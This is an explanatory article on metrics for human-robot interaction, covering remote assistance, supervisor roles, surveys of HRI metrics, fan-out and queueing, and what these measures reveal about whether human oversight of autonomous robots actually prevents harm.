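# Metrics for human-robot interaction and what they show about the safety of human oversight

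## What does a person who oversees an autonomous robot do, and what can be measured?

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of how people and robots communicate, share tasks and affect each other. Part of the field concerns oversight. Robots now carry passengers, work fields and search damaged buildings largely by themselves, yet few engineers expect them to cope with everything they meet, so a person stays on hand to watch, advise, stop or take over. This person is the supervisor, and may look after one robot or many. (Much of the literature writes "operator" for the same job.)

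Researchers have proposed dozens of metrics for how well a person and a robot work together. Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues made an early attempt to agree on a common set in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (2006). They wanted to assess how much effort the human and the robot must each contribute to a task. Someone worried about accidents needs to know instead whether the supervisor would notice a dangerous robot error, choose the right response and carry it out in time. How far existing metrics can show this depends first on what the supervisor's job is.

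### Kinds of control and human roles

In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. For example, a technician teleoperates a bomb-disposal robot by driving it up to a suspect package and working its arm while watching through its camera.

In supervisory control, the robot acts by itself while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. For example, the European farm-machinery association CEMA says in *The new machinery regulation is published* that the EU's new rules provide for driverless farm machines that send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart them.

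Robotaxis use remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. According to AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicles, a car that meets conditions it wasn't designed for should bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", typically a safe stop, and can request guidance from a person. There are no sharp boundaries between these arrangements. Steinfeld and colleagues chose tasks for their metrics, such as getting a robot from one place to another, because they can be done with any degree of autonomy, from pure teleoperation to full autonomy.

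*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by where the person's input enters the vehicle's driving software, which it divides into sense, plan and act stages. If the input enters at the sense or plan stage, the person is assisting and the car still drives. If it goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving. The equipment does not determine which it is, so a person can turn a steering wheel and still only be assisting. Suppose a car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and requests help, and the remote person steers as if to continue over it. The software may treat this only as evidence that the shadow is harmless and then proceed on its own plan.

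Responsibility for avoiding a collision is divided in the same way. A remote driver is responsible for it, whereas under remote assistance the car is, as long as it stays within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its makers designed it. But Shi and colleagues note that when the assistant tells the car that an area is drivable, the car may disregard an object it had detected there, and can then no longer reliably avoid a collision. They regard continuous monitoring by the person as mandatory in that case. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance, but an assistant's advice can still lead to a collision.

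Terms also vary between sources. Shi and colleagues use "teleoperation" for every kind of remote operation. In the French rules summarised by DGITM (2024), a directorate of the transport ministry, the "operator" intervenes and the "supervisor" checks that people follow the intervention procedures. A count of supervisors in one document may therefore leave out people counted as supervisors in another.

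The most widely used list of human roles comes from Jean Scholtz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Scholtz, in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002), distinguished five:

- The supervisor monitors the robot and sees that any intervention it needs goes to the right person.
- The operator works "inside" the robot, adjusting its control settings, changing its behaviour or teleoperating it.
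- The mechanic adjusts physical parts, such as a camera.
- The peer, or teammate, works alongside the robot and can give it commands that suit the moment but leave the mission unchanged.
- The bystander gives no commands but shares the robot's space, and needs some idea of what it will do next.

*Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (Scholtz, 2003) proposes what information people and robots need at each level of interaction. It compares the supervisor of a self-driving vehicle to a driving coach who works remotely. As the student improves, the coach can pay less attention and speak up only at signs of trouble. In practice, one person often combines several roles, and the supervisor may well be the one who takes over. When different people hold the roles, the handoff between them also takes time.

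### From a visible problem to an avoided harm

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop and sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred.

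To prevent a harm, a supervisor must be able to see the problem, notice it, understand it, choose a response that will avert the harm, and carry it out in time. In Austin, one of these steps failed before the agent replied, and the NTSB, whose investigation was still open, did not say why. Counting wrong answers would not reveal the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the agent's screen did not show the signals clearly, the agent needs a better picture. If the agent overlooked the signals, the display should draw attention to them. If the agent saw the signals but misjudged them, the trouble may lie in training or in the wording of the question.

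Different families of metrics look at different steps:

| Step | What has to hold | Metrics that look at it |
|---|---|---|
| The problem becomes visible | The evidence reaches the supervisor early enough | Checks of what the display contains; delay and picture quality; how reliably the robot asks for help |
| Someone notices it | The supervisor is attending to the right robot and the right cue | Share of problems detected; time to notice an alert |
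| The person understands it | The supervisor grasps what it means and what will happen next | Questions that test situation awareness |
| The person chooses a response | The supervisor can tell cases that need action from those that do not | Hit rate and false alarm rate; share of correct choices |
| The person carries it out in time | The supervisor has the authority, skill and working controls | Response time; takeover time; latency |
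| Harm is avoided | The response works | Injuries, collisions and near misses, with and without supervision |

The hit rate is the share of cases needing intervention in which the supervisor intervened, and the false alarm rate is the share of cases not needing intervention in which the supervisor intervened anyway. Both also depend on the earlier steps, because a supervisor who has not seen a problem cannot intervene for the right reason. Measures of workload and of how many robots one person can handle do not have a separate row, because too little attention can weaken any step.

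Response time also combines several steps, which Steinfeld and colleagues list as the time to deliver the robot's request, the time for the person to notice it, the time to grasp the situation and plan, and the time to act. A slow network and a confused supervisor can produce the same total, so the total alone doesn't distinguish between them. They suggest starting the clock either when the person recognises the problem or when the robot asks for help. Both options leave out the time when the robot is going wrong and neither party knows it, which can be the dangerous period.

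Research on pilots gives some reason to expect that people overseeing robots will have trouble with perception. Scholtz cites a finding that 76% of pilots' errors in situation awareness (perceiving what matters, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next) came from problems perceiving the information they needed. Pilots sit inside the machine and have long training, so the figure may not apply to someone who watches a robot through a camera.

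The clearest recent account of what all these steps are for is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers who met in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It covers AI systems in general, with autonomous vehicles among its examples, and defines effective human oversight as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". It describes three ways this can happen. In handover, a person takes over from a system that has failed or reached the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the most demanding of the three, a person corrects the errors and leaves the good outputs alone, so that the pair does better than either would alone.

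They name three conditions for error detection: the errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify them, and the available interventions must work. All three are needed. Even an alert supervisor can't help if the display looks normal while the robot is failing, and a correct diagnosis won't prevent a collision if the stop command arrives too late. Timing is also part of the account of human control that Liu and Xu (2025) adopt in *Human-controllable AI*, which defines control as making informed choices soon enough to influence the system.

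Gaube and colleagues add that supervisors also need permission to act and the willingness to do so. Stopping a robot may cost money or damage reputations, and an organisation can set productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the robot's proposals. A supervisor who has seen and understood a problem may therefore still let it pass.

Their definition of effective oversight is based on harm, so only the last row of the table measures effectiveness itself. The other rows measure conditions for effectiveness. Researchers can combine these measurements to estimate effectiveness if they know how likely each step is to succeed after the earlier steps have succeeded.

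Other people oversee the robot besides the person at the screen. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight from slower layers, in which developers watch for patterns and change the system, and compliance staff enforce rules. Both kinds of oversight were involved in the Austin school bus case. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an evaluation of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, and in December Waymo notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The agent gave the wrong answer a month after that.

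### Three meanings of safety

People who write about robots use the word "safety" for several things, and it is easy to mistake a good figure for one of them for a good figure for another. The first is the safety of people near the robot, such as passengers, pedestrians and pupils boarding a bus. The second is the safety of the robot and its mission, which suffers when a search robot rolls into a ditch, even if nobody is nearby. The third is the protection that the supervisor adds, which is the difference between the harm that occurs with the supervisor and the harm that would have occurred without one.

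In Austin, the car was undamaged and continued its trip, but pupils were exposed to a danger that a crash count would miss. The car had stopped without human help and drove on after the supervisor's answer, which suggests that on this occasion the supervisor made the situation less safe. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce errors.

According to the standard definition from the engineering body SAE, which Shi and colleagues quote, the purpose of remote assistance is "to facilitate trip continuation". A company that judges its remote assistants by how quickly stopped cars get moving again is measuring mission performance, and the reply from Novi was a success by that measure.

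Scores for a whole system have a related weakness, which is that they do not separate what the human did from what the robot did. Steinfeld and colleagues describe a test arena for search-and-rescue robots that had this problem. It scored teams with formulas such as the number of victims found minus penalties. Similarly, a low accident rate for a supervised fleet may be due to vigilant supervisors or to software that would have done as well without them.

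### Metrics and proxies

A metric is a rule for turning observations into a number that people can compare across robots, designs or supervisors. Steinfeld and colleagues give a simple example, the ratio of human time to robot time. If a person spends five minutes entering a route and the robot then drives for an hour, the ratio is 1:12. This directly measures how the time was divided, but it is at best a proxy for safety, meaning a quantity people record because it should vary with the one they care about.

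Much of what matters in oversight is mental, so proxies are hard to avoid. For example, an experimenter could ask supervisors how far a distant robot is tilting to find out whether they can tell. Steinfeld and colleagues mention an indirect method, seeing whether supervisors pick level paths across uneven ground. It is sensible to infer awareness of tilt from these choices, but a supervisor might also pick a level path out of habit or because it was shorter.

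Some proxies are worse, because a change in either direction can have a good or a bad explanation. Steinfeld and colleagues count "interventions", their word for unplanned interactions, per unit of time as a sign of how much work a robot's navigation requires. If the number falls by half, the robot may have improved, or the supervisor may have stopped looking. To tell which, someone has to know how many situations called for an intervention, which the count does not include.

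Scholtz proposed splitting the evaluation into two parts. One tests whether the person has the information needed to see that an intervention is necessary, and the other tests whether the person and robot then carry it out. Users may have all the information they need and still fail, for instance if the robot does not respond correctly to the command. They may also succeed without the right information, and an evaluation that looks only at results will count that as good supervision. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a metric measures the quality it is meant to measure. In robot supervision, success without the right information is the more worrying case, because the same person will be on duty next time and will be just as uninformed.

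## What do surveys of human-robot interaction metrics cover?

Surveys of HRI metrics have gathered more than a hundred measures, most of which describe how well a person and a robot get work done. Some bear on whether a supervisor would catch a dangerous error. But one of the largest surveys classifies many of these as measures of efficiency or timing rather than safety, and its short list of metrics for general use omits the rates that would reveal missed dangers.

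### A toolkit from 2006

Steinfeld and colleagues started from the task. They took five kinds of work that mobile robots do and listed metrics for each:

- Navigation is moving the robot from one place to another. Its metrics include the area covered, the deviation from the planned route and the obstacles that the robot failed to avoid.
- Perception is making sense of the robot's surroundings, usually through its camera. Experimenters can measure the share of objects that a person detects, or ask the person whether the robot will collide with something that is moving.
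- Management is coordinating people and robots. Its metrics include fan-out, an estimate of how many similar robots one person can handle at once, and the time a person takes to respond when a robot has a problem.
- Manipulation is acting on objects, for example with an arm. A key metric is the number of unintended contacts between the arm and its surroundings.
- Social tasks include guiding visitors and helping patients. The metrics here include trust, engagement and how far people cooperate with the robot.

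One of the management metrics suits oversight particularly well. Many robots can operate with more or less autonomy, and Steinfeld and colleagues proposed checking whether the person recognises which level a situation requires and switches to it. An experimenter can stage an event that the robot can't get through alone, such as one that depends on an object it can't detect, and see whether the human and robot end up at the right level. Because the experimenter knows the right level in advance, this tests the supervisor's choice, not just how busy they were. In some anecdotes from real deployments, such a switch might have prevented a failure.

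Steinfeld and colleagues then proposed metrics that apply to any of the five tasks, and grouped them by whether they describe the whole system, the supervisor or the robot.

| Describes | Metric | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| System | Effectiveness | Share of the mission completed with the autonomy that the designers intended |
| System | Efficiency | Time to complete the task |
| System | Subjective ratings | Opinions of everyone with a stake in the result, such as the medical team in a rescue |
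| System | Sharing of control | Requests for help from the robot and from the person; interruptions that the person rates as non-critical |
| System | Interaction effort | Effort that the person spends on working with the robots |
| Supervisor | Situation awareness | Questions about the current situation |
| Supervisor | Workload | Ratings by the supervisor |
| Supervisor | Accuracy of mental models | Match between the person's expectations and how the robot works |
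| Robot | Self-awareness | Qualitative judgement of whether the robot knows its limits and detects its own faults |
| Robot | Awareness of humans | Skill at detecting people and adapting to them |
| Robot | Autonomy | Neglect tolerance, or how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level |

The effectiveness metric can conflict with safety because every human intervention lowers the score, including one that saves a pedestrian. Steinfeld and colleagues give the example of a robot that is meant to be fully autonomous and completes its task, but needs a human to intervene 20% of the time. They would call this system 80% effective. That is a sensible way to judge the robot's autonomy, but the system would score higher if its supervisor overlooked the same problems and the robot still finished the mission.

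Steinfeld and colleagues also warned of factors that can distort these numbers:

- Communications can suffer from delay, jitter (variation in the delay) and limited bandwidth. Video compression, for example, may remove details that the supervisor needs.
- The robot itself may respond slowly, because it is computing a new path or because its display updates late.
- Users differ in training, motivation and stress. The workspace, the repetitiveness of the task, the visibility and the person's role matter as well.

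A reader can compare results from two laboratories only if both describe these conditions.

To illustrate their metrics, Steinfeld and colleagues described a study comparing two displays for teleoperated robots. One display merged laser measurements with video, and the other showed them side by side. Participants drove simulated and real robots through mazes while the experimenters recorded collisions, completion time and average speed. Participants also rated effort, confidence and ease of learning, and said which display they preferred. Steinfeld and colleagues concluded that these metrics allowed an effective comparison, which is fair for choosing a display. But the participants steered the whole time and never had to notice when a robot driving itself had gone wrong, so the example does not test the metrics for supervision.

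### Forty-two metrics and three criticisms

Seven years later, in *Survey of metrics for human-robot interaction*, Murphy and Schreckenghost (2013) identified 42 metrics in 29 papers that had proposed or applied them. They classified each metric by what it measures directly: 7 measure the human, 6 the robot and 29 the system.

They divided the 29 system metrics into productivity, efficiency, reliability, safety and coactivity. Roboticists use "coactivity" for joint work in which a human and a robot each depend on what the other is doing, as when a robot searches a room while a person interprets its pictures and tells it where to look next. A measure of coactivity might record how often each needs the other's help.

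About two thirds of the metrics describe the system, and only one in six describes the human directly. This emphasis suits comparisons of whole teams, but it is less helpful for judging oversight because system scores combine the supervisor's contribution with the robot's.

Murphy and Schreckenghost also objected that many of the metrics have no functional or generalizable mechanism for measuring the feature in question. For example, in the 2006 toolkit, Steinfeld and colleagues suggest assessing self-awareness by judging whether a robot understands its limitations, monitors its own health and recovers from faults, but they give no scale. Without one, two laboratories can't compare their robots' self-awareness. This is a serious gap for a supervisor, because a robot that doesn't recognise its own trouble won't ask for help.

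Another criticism was that researchers often infer the quality of an interaction by observing only the robot or only the human, which introduces noise and error. For example, how well a supervisor and a robot share control depends on both of them, but the 2006 toolkit measures it partly by counting the robot's requests for help. Like a low count of interventions, a low count of requests is ambiguous, because the robot may rarely need help or may often fail to detect that it needs help.

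Finally, they argued that the metrics focus on agents rather than capabilities, and so don't help designers decide which autonomous capabilities suit which tasks. For example, a neglect tolerance of ten minutes means that a robot can work that long without attention, but it doesn't show whether the robot is weakest at finding its way, avoiding obstacles or recognising people. Steinfeld and colleagues had already conceded that the metric mixes the difficulty of the task, the robot's ability, the interface and the user, and that it can't provide details such as how the robot fails. A supervisor needs to know how the robot fails, because one that tends to get lost requires a different kind of watching from one that tends to miss pedestrians.

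### Where later reviews put safety

Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020) later tried to establish a common set of metrics in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*. They widened the subject from robots to human-machine teams, which include teams with software assistants. They considered 188 articles, treated 77 as primary sources and identified more than 100 metrics.

They then classified metrics by function as efficiency, timing, mission or safety. Safety is the smallest class, with 8 of the 72 entries, or 11%. It contains risk to humans, critical hazards, general health, fatigue, stress, self-awareness, human awareness and situation awareness.

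The survey covers more about oversight than its "safety" class suggests, because much of what a safety investigator would want is in the other classes. It lists the number of collisions under efficiency, along with the rates of true and false, positive and negative interactions, which are closely related to the hit rate and false alarm rate. It lists the time a person takes to intervene under timing. The share of metrics labelled "safety" is therefore a poor way to rank surveys by how much they cover supervision.

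The short list is more revealing. From their collection Damacharla and colleagues chose ten metrics for general use:

- For the human, they chose judgement, attention allocation, mental computation and human error. Under human error they concentrate on mode error, in which the machine's actual mode of operation differs from the intended one.
- For the machine, they chose robot attention demand (the share of time that a person spends interacting with a robot), machine state and machine errors.
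- For the team, they chose productive time, cohesion and interventions.

The list includes none of the eight entries in the safety class and none of the interaction rates. The selection rules partly explain these omissions. Damacharla and colleagues preferred metrics of performance and efficiency. They wanted each metric to apply in every field they considered, from search and navigation to healthcare, and they required at least one objective, non-invasive way to measure it. They left out trust and fatigue, which they considered important, partly because they found no concrete objective methods for measuring them.

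Rules like these favour quantities that researchers already find easy to measure. Timing a task is easy in any field, but to report the share of dangers a supervisor missed, an experimenter usually has to plant the dangers in advance and decide the right response to each.

Attention, judgement, mode error and interventions correspond to things a supervisor must get right, but the measures behind them are weaker than their place on the list suggests. For judgement, Damacharla and colleagues cite tests on samples of 1,200 to 10,600 people, most of which gave accurate results, but add that people may judge differently in the real world than in an experimental scenario. For attention, they recommend combining eye tracking with a record of how the person uses the interface, but note that the link between gaze and thought is limited. For example, a supervisor can look straight at a failing robot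 without noticing the failure.

The team metrics are even less settled. Damacharla and colleagues say that there is no standard way yet to measure cohesion in human-machine teams, and that interventions need more study before anyone can base a standard on them. They hypothesize that a team's performance rises with the number of interventions up to a point and then falls. Only one of the three team metrics, productive time (a sum of hours worked), is ready for use.

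Other reviews are narrower. *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) found 25 different outcomes in the studies it examined. Performance and acceptance made up 36% each, social and emotional outcomes 21%, and perceptions of the robot's personality 7%, with no category for safety. Apraiz Iriarte reviewed ways of evaluating people's experience of robots and identified 24 articles, 15 of which reported experiments. *Evaluating Quality in Human-Robot Interaction* (Coronado, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2022) classified both performance and "human-centered" measures with manufacturing in mind.

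Readers who use these reviews to learn what the field usually measures will mostly find measures of whether the task was completed and whether people liked the robot. A review of robot personality can reasonably leave out emergency stops, but the reviews as a group still give readers mostly these two kinds of measure.

Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, compared their survey with 12 earlier ones. They judged that only two, by Murphy and Schreckenghost and by Damacharla and colleagues, fully address metrics, while five do so partly and five not at all. None fully addresses testbeds, the shared set-ups in which different laboratories could try the same metric. They also report that a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams covered mostly laboratory work and lacked safety metrics.

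| Review | Scope | Material | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Schreckenghost | Human-robot interaction | 29 papers, 42 metrics | One of five classes of system metric |
| Damacharla and colleagues | Human-machine teams | 188 articles, over 100 metrics | 8 of 72 classified entries; none of the final ten |
| *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* | Personality in healthcare robotics | 25 outcomes | No category |
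| Chen and colleagues | Human-machine teaming | Comparison with 12 earlier surveys | Not among the 12 criteria of the comparison |

The comparison by Chen and colleagues warrants some caution. They rate their own survey as fully addressing all 12 criteria, and they write that Murphy and Schreckenghost's 2013 survey omitted safety, although safety is one of its five classes. They may have meant that the earlier survey did not discuss safety at length. Either way, a reader who relied only on the 2025 account would be misled about what the 2013 classification contains.

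### Measuring teamwork

Another way to address the shortcomings of existing metrics is to measure how a team divides and coordinates its work. In *Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* (2022), Ma, Ijtsma and colleagues argued that measuring performance and efficiency is not enough to evaluate teams of several humans and several robots. They developed five teamwork metrics, drawing on cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and machines as one working system. The metrics capture cognitive aspects of teamwork and ecological ones, which come from the work and its surroundings.

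Ma and colleagues used the metrics to compare several ways of organising a human-robot team in a case study of spacecraft maintenance. The teamwork metrics showed differences that were not apparent from performance and efficiency alone. Ma and colleagues recommend using them alongside the older metrics.

This partly answers the complaint that metrics describe agents one at a time. It also matters for oversight, because two teams might finish a repair equally fast while one relies on a single person to watch everything. The case study supports the claim that speed and completion leave out some differences between teams, but one case study can't establish that teams with better teamwork scores miss fewer errors.

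### Do the 2013 criticisms still hold?

The complaint about measurement remains the most valid. Damacharla and colleagues list several machine metrics that still had no quantitative form, including usability and "level of autonomy discrepancies". Steinfeld and colleagues had suggested staged tests for the latter. The list also includes collision count, which is odd because the maze study had measured it by counting collisions.

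A metric can mean different things in different studies, even when it has a formula. In *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR*, Amine, Aldilati and colleagues (2023) had ten people direct two simulated delivery robots while solving a jigsaw puzzle. They gave commands either through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa or with a keyboard and mouse. The average robot attention demand was 0.44 with voice and 0.75 with keyboard and mouse. Damacharla and colleagues define fan-out as the inverse of robot attention demand, so by their definition the fan-out was about 2.3 robots with voice and 1.3 with keyboard and mouse.

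Amine and colleagues instead divided the total task time by the attention demand, which gave 578 seconds for voice and 314 for keyboard and mouse. These results are in seconds, so they can't be read as numbers of robots. The formula also gives longer tasks higher scores, and people took longer with voice (254 seconds against 234). For the same experiment, the advantage of voice is about 70% on the first definition and 84% on the second.

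Researchers also continue to write their own questionnaires. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), for example, compared three ways for a robot to interact with a person during a task with coloured bricks. The study recorded completion time, errors and requests for help, then asked participants to rate 25 statements compiled from earlier studies. It combined the ratings into a task score, an emotional score and a robot score. These scores can rank the three conditions, but they cannot be compared with scores from studies that asked different questions.

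Several groups are working towards standard ways to measure human-robot interaction. Bagchi, Marvel and colleagues, in *Workshop Report*, describe a 2021 workshop, the third in an annual series, on how to assess robots repeatably and independently. *Benchmarking Teamwork of Humans and Cobots* surveys metrics for industrial robots that work beside people, and reports a demand for standardised benchmarks. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) still describes interaction metrics that are as objective and universal as possible as a goal. Glaw (2026), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, calls for standard definitions and instruments in that area, and for studies that go beyond short laboratory tasks.

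Progress toward common metrics seems more likely on single tasks. In *Object Handovers*, Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020) proposed a minimal set of metrics for robots that pass objects to people or receive them. Handover researchers study roughly the same event, which has a clear beginning and end. Supervision has no such standard event, and Steinfeld and colleagues doubted from the start that one set of metrics could fit every application.

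Damacharla and colleagues infer a person's trust in a machine from fan-out and robot attention demand, reasoning that people attend more to robots they trust less. This inference is unreliable because a supervisor may also watch a robot closely when it enters a crowded street, even if their trust in it has not changed.

Direct measurement is more common in research on physical interaction, where robots and people touch. According to *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), researchers in that field record contact forces, collisions and the minimum distance between person and robot. These are good measures of danger to someone nearby, but they don't measure whether a supervisor noticed it.

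There has been some progress on measuring capabilities. The same review recommends measuring how accurately and how quickly a robot predicts what a person intends, which tests one capability rather than the whole robot. Ma and colleagues' teamwork metrics help with the related question of how to organise a team. But much new work still concerns output. For example, *Productivity assessment in multi-human multi-robot manufacturing teams* (Di Matteo, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) proposes new indicators of productivity.

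Most of this recent evidence comes from people who work beside robots, so it applies only indirectly to people who supervise robots from a distance. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* warns that existing metrics rarely assess tail risks, the rare events that do the most damage, and this warning applies to remote supervision too. The paper recommends statistics on the worst cases, such as the average of the highest contact forces, instead of an average over all contact forces.

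Supervisors face the same difficulty, because the errors they must catch may be rare. In the experiment by Amine and colleagues, every command and every task succeeded under both control methods. Participants could divide their attention between the robots and the puzzle without harm, so the results don't show what they would have done if a robot had gone wrong.

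## How much attention does a robot need, and how many can one person supervise?

A supervisor with several robots has to leave most of them alone most of the time. How many robots one person can handle depends on how long each robot works well without attention and how much of the supervisor's time it takes when it does need attention. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) turned this idea into linked metrics that researchers still use and amend.

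### From neglect to fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich start from task effectiveness, which can be any measure of how well the robot is currently doing its job. For a robot heading to a target, it could be how fast the robot is approaching. They then consider how effectiveness changes when the user turns to something else.

Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot in a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction, and it travels that way until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. On a single trip, its effectiveness stays level and then drops to zero. The distance to the next obstacle varies from trip to trip, so average effectiveness over many trips declines gradually. They call this gradual decline the neglect curve.

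Neglect tolerance (NT) is the time this curve takes to fall below a chosen threshold, the lowest effectiveness that is still acceptable. A field with more rocks stops the robot sooner, so NT depends on the surroundings as well as the robot.

Researchers usually measure interaction effort (IE) as the time that each interaction takes. The robot therefore goes through a cycle of IE seconds with attention and NT seconds without. As a share of this cycle, the robot attention demand is:

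RAD = IE / (IE + NT)

The rest of the cycle is the person's free time:

FT = 1 − RAD = NT / (IE + NT)

If the person fills this free time with more robots of the same kind, the fan-out is the number of times that one robot's share fits into the whole:

FO = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE = NT / IE + 1

Suppose a delivery robot needs 30 seconds of attention and then works alone for 270 seconds. Its attention demand is 30/300, or 0.1. The supervisor is free for the other 90% of the time, which is enough for nine more robots, so the fan-out is 10. An ordinary car has a neglect tolerance close to zero, so its attention demand is close to 1 and one person can drive only one car.

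A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening NT or shortening IE, but lengthening NT can also lengthen IE. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions would take so long that the attention demand would rise.

Slowing the robot down also raises NT, because the robot then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested this with simulated robots. One type had a mean fan-out of 1.62 at the highest speed and 4.44 at a fifth of that speed. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing robots down is a poor way to get them to their targets quickly. It may still be an improvement for someone worried about collisions. A higher fan-out can therefore mean that a robot has become cleverer or only that it has become slower.

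### How researchers measure the quantities

Interaction effort is hard to observe because most of it is mental. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. An experimenter can time the mouse clicks, but these are usually the smallest part of the effort. Researchers therefore measure free time or fan-out and infer interaction effort from that.

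One method is to give people a secondary task, such as mental arithmetic, while they control a robot. The more sums they complete without the robot's performance dropping, the more free time they must have had. Rearranging the formula for free time gives IE = NT × (1 − FT) / FT, which in the example is 270 × 0.1 / 0.9, or 30 seconds. The number of sums completed is only an indirect measure of free time, so Olsen and Goodrich use the result to compare interfaces, not to measure effort in actual seconds.

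Another method is to add robots until the team stops achieving more, and to take the team size at that point as the fan-out. This measures a real benefit, but the experimenter has to run many trials at each team size.

An easier way to measure fan-out is to give people more robots than they can use and count, at regular intervals, how many are active. Olsen and Wood did this in races with cash prizes. Eight people competed at a time, each using 18 simulated robots to search a maze for 10 targets. Mean fan-out was 1.46 for robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 for those that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 for those that planned a path around them. When Olsen and Wood reduced the density of obstacles from 35% to 22%, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.09.

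All three robot types had the same interface, so interaction effort should have been the same for each, and Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in either of these tests. When they switched to a smaller display that required scrolling, the effort rose by 25% to 46%. These results support using interaction effort to compare interfaces. But with the simplest robots and the small display, people could barely keep one robot going, and the effort no longer matched that of the other types. The formula seems to work less well when fan-out is close to 1.

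None of these methods measures whether the robots were safe. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active if it was moving, and their simulated robots could not crash. They note that real robots run into obstacles and fall into holes. A person who kept nine simulated robots moving might not be able to supervise nine robots that could injure someone.

### Trust affects the measurements

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect tolerance as a property of the robot and its surroundings. They put a simulated robot at a random place with a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than the periods for which people actually left robots alone.

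Videotapes showed three reasons for this. People redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. They gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them to get past small obstacles. And robots were often moving while someone was still attending to them, so activity and neglect overlapped.

Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect tolerance with activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out is then activity time divided by interaction time. This fits behaviour better, but the measurement now depends on the user. A complacent supervisor who leaves a robot alone for five minutes will produce a higher fan-out than a nervous one who redirects the same robot every 20 seconds, even though the complacent supervisor's arrangement may be more dangerous.

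In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson, Goodrich and colleagues try to separate the two influences. They replace neglect time with two measures, how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the human estimates it can. The first sets an upper limit on fan-out. The less accurate the human's estimate, the further the achieved fan-out falls below that limit. In their experiment, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate. A second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a different domain.

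When a person misjudges a robot, the direction of the error matters for safety as well as its size. Someone who underestimates the robot wastes attention on it, but someone who overestimates it may still be looking elsewhere when it starts to fail. Measuring the person's estimate separately distinguishes these cases, which the old neglect time measure did not.

### What happens when robots need help at random

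A supervisor could reach the fan-out of 10 in the delivery example only if each robot needed help just as the supervisor finished with the one before. Real robots get into trouble at irregular times, so sometimes several need help at once and sometimes none do.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much this matters. Suppose that one supervisor helps robots in the order they ask, and that a robot stops while it waits. Suppose also that working periods average 270 seconds, interactions average 30 seconds, and both vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. A working robot is then equally likely to need help in the next second whether it has been working for ten seconds or ten minutes.

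When n of the N robots are stopped, including the one receiving help, the other N − n are still working, and another stops at an average rate of (N − n)/270 per second. The supervisor restarts robots at a rate of 1/30 per second. In the long run, the system must move from n stopped robots to n + 1 as often as it moves back. The probability of n + 1 stopped robots is therefore (N − n)/9 times the probability of n.

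For ten robots, the weight for no stopped robots is 1. The weight for one stopped robot is 10/9, for two it is 10/9 × 9/9, for three it is 10/9 × 9/9 × 8/9, and so on up to ten. The eleven weights add up to 5.954. The probability that no robot is stopped is 1/5.954, or 16.8%, so the supervisor is busy 83.2% of the time.

A supervisor who is busy 83.2% of the time with 30-second jobs finishes one every 30/0.832 = 36.06 seconds, so with ten robots, each gets a turn every 360.6 seconds on average. The robot works for 270 of those seconds and receives help for 30, which leaves about 61 seconds of waiting. With five robots, the weights add up to 1.905, the supervisor is busy 47.5% of the time, and the average wait is about 16 seconds.

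| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Requests that have to wait | Requests that wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 16 s | 39% | 2% |
| 7 | 64% | 29 s | 56% | 5% |
| 10 | 83% | 61 s | 78% | 17% |

Doubling the team from five robots to ten makes the average wait nearly four times as long and very long waits about nine times as common. The average wait can therefore look tolerable even when one request in six goes unanswered for more than two minutes.

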